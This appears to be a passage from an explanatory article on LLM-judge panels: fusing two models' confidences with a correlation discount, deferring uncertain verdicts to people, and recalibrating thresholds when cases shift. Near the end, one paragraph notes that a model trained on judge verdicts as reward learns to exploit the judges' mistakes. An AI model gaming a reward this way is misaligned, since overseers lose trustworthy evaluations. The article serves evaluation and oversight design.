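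For example, suppose one model's confidence goes from 70% to 85%, the other's goes from 80% to 82%, and the learned threshold is 0.5. The first model's log-odds rise by 0.89, so its new answer is used. The second's rise by only 0.13, so its original answer is kept, at 80%. If the two answers agree, adding their log-odds gives 96%, and multiplying the sum by a discount of 0.65 lowers this to 88%. If they disagree, the first model's answer is chosen, with a discounted confidence of 56%.

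The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, so two models were typically worth about 1.3 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 in the standard formula for correlated judges. The discount never changes which answer wins, but it cut the calibration error of the combined confidence from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. Without the discount, the agreeing answers had a combined confidence of 96%, and a system that acts only above 90% would accept them. With the discount, their confidence falls to 88%, and the system would send them to a person.

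The experiments used 30 pairs of small open models on yes-or-no questions, stance detection, hate speech detection and college exam questions. The researchers measured how fast accuracy rises as a system defers more of its least confident answers. On this measure, fusion beat a single model's confidence after debating only disagreements in 28 of 30 pairs with token probabilities and in 27 with stated confidence. The median gain was a little over two points.

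Fusion without debate did almost as well. When the program combined only the two first answers, the median loss was 0.08 points with token probabilities and 0.45 with stated confidence, although the paper describes that version as substantially less effective. Most of the benefit seems to come from using both models' confidence, and debate adds little, at least for one round between two small models.

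A program could use the fused confidence instead of the average as the score for conformal prediction. The guarantee would still hold, because it holds for any score. A score that ranks right verdicts above wrong ones more reliably should also lead to fewer deferrals. Neither paper tests this combination.

### When the cases change

All three methods learn from labeled cases and assume that new cases resemble them. The experiments mostly ensured this by splitting each benchmark at random, so they don't show how well the methods work on cases that differ from the labeled ones. *From Debate to Decision* lists this as a limitation and gives the example of setting a threshold on one year's exam and using it on the next.

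In the last round, with a 95% target, an answer needed at least 26% of the probability to enter the set in math, but only 0.3% in law. Using the math cutoff for law would probably have let through most of law's 162 wrong consensuses, because the system would have answered whenever no second option reached 26%.

The panel's behavior might not reveal a change like this. In the two-verdict example, the system acts above 70% confidence. If new cases contain a trick that fools all the judges, the judges may be as confident as before, and the system will defer at the usual rate while more of its verdicts are wrong. Changing a model's version or editing the debate prompt can have the same effect, so after each such change the judges should debate the labeled cases again and the threshold should be reset.

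The problem is worse when the verdicts serve as a training reward. As the model learns to exploit the judges' mistakes, the cases become less like the labeled ones, so a threshold set before training could become unreliable.

Separate thresholds for different kinds of cases help if the kinds are known, but each threshold needs its own labels. A system could also collect new labels from the people who review deferred cases. Those labels alone would be unrepresentative because they cover only the cases where the panel was unsure, so someone also has to check a random sample of the verdicts the system gave on its own. If a sample of 60 contains no mistakes, the error rate among such verdicts is probably below 5%.
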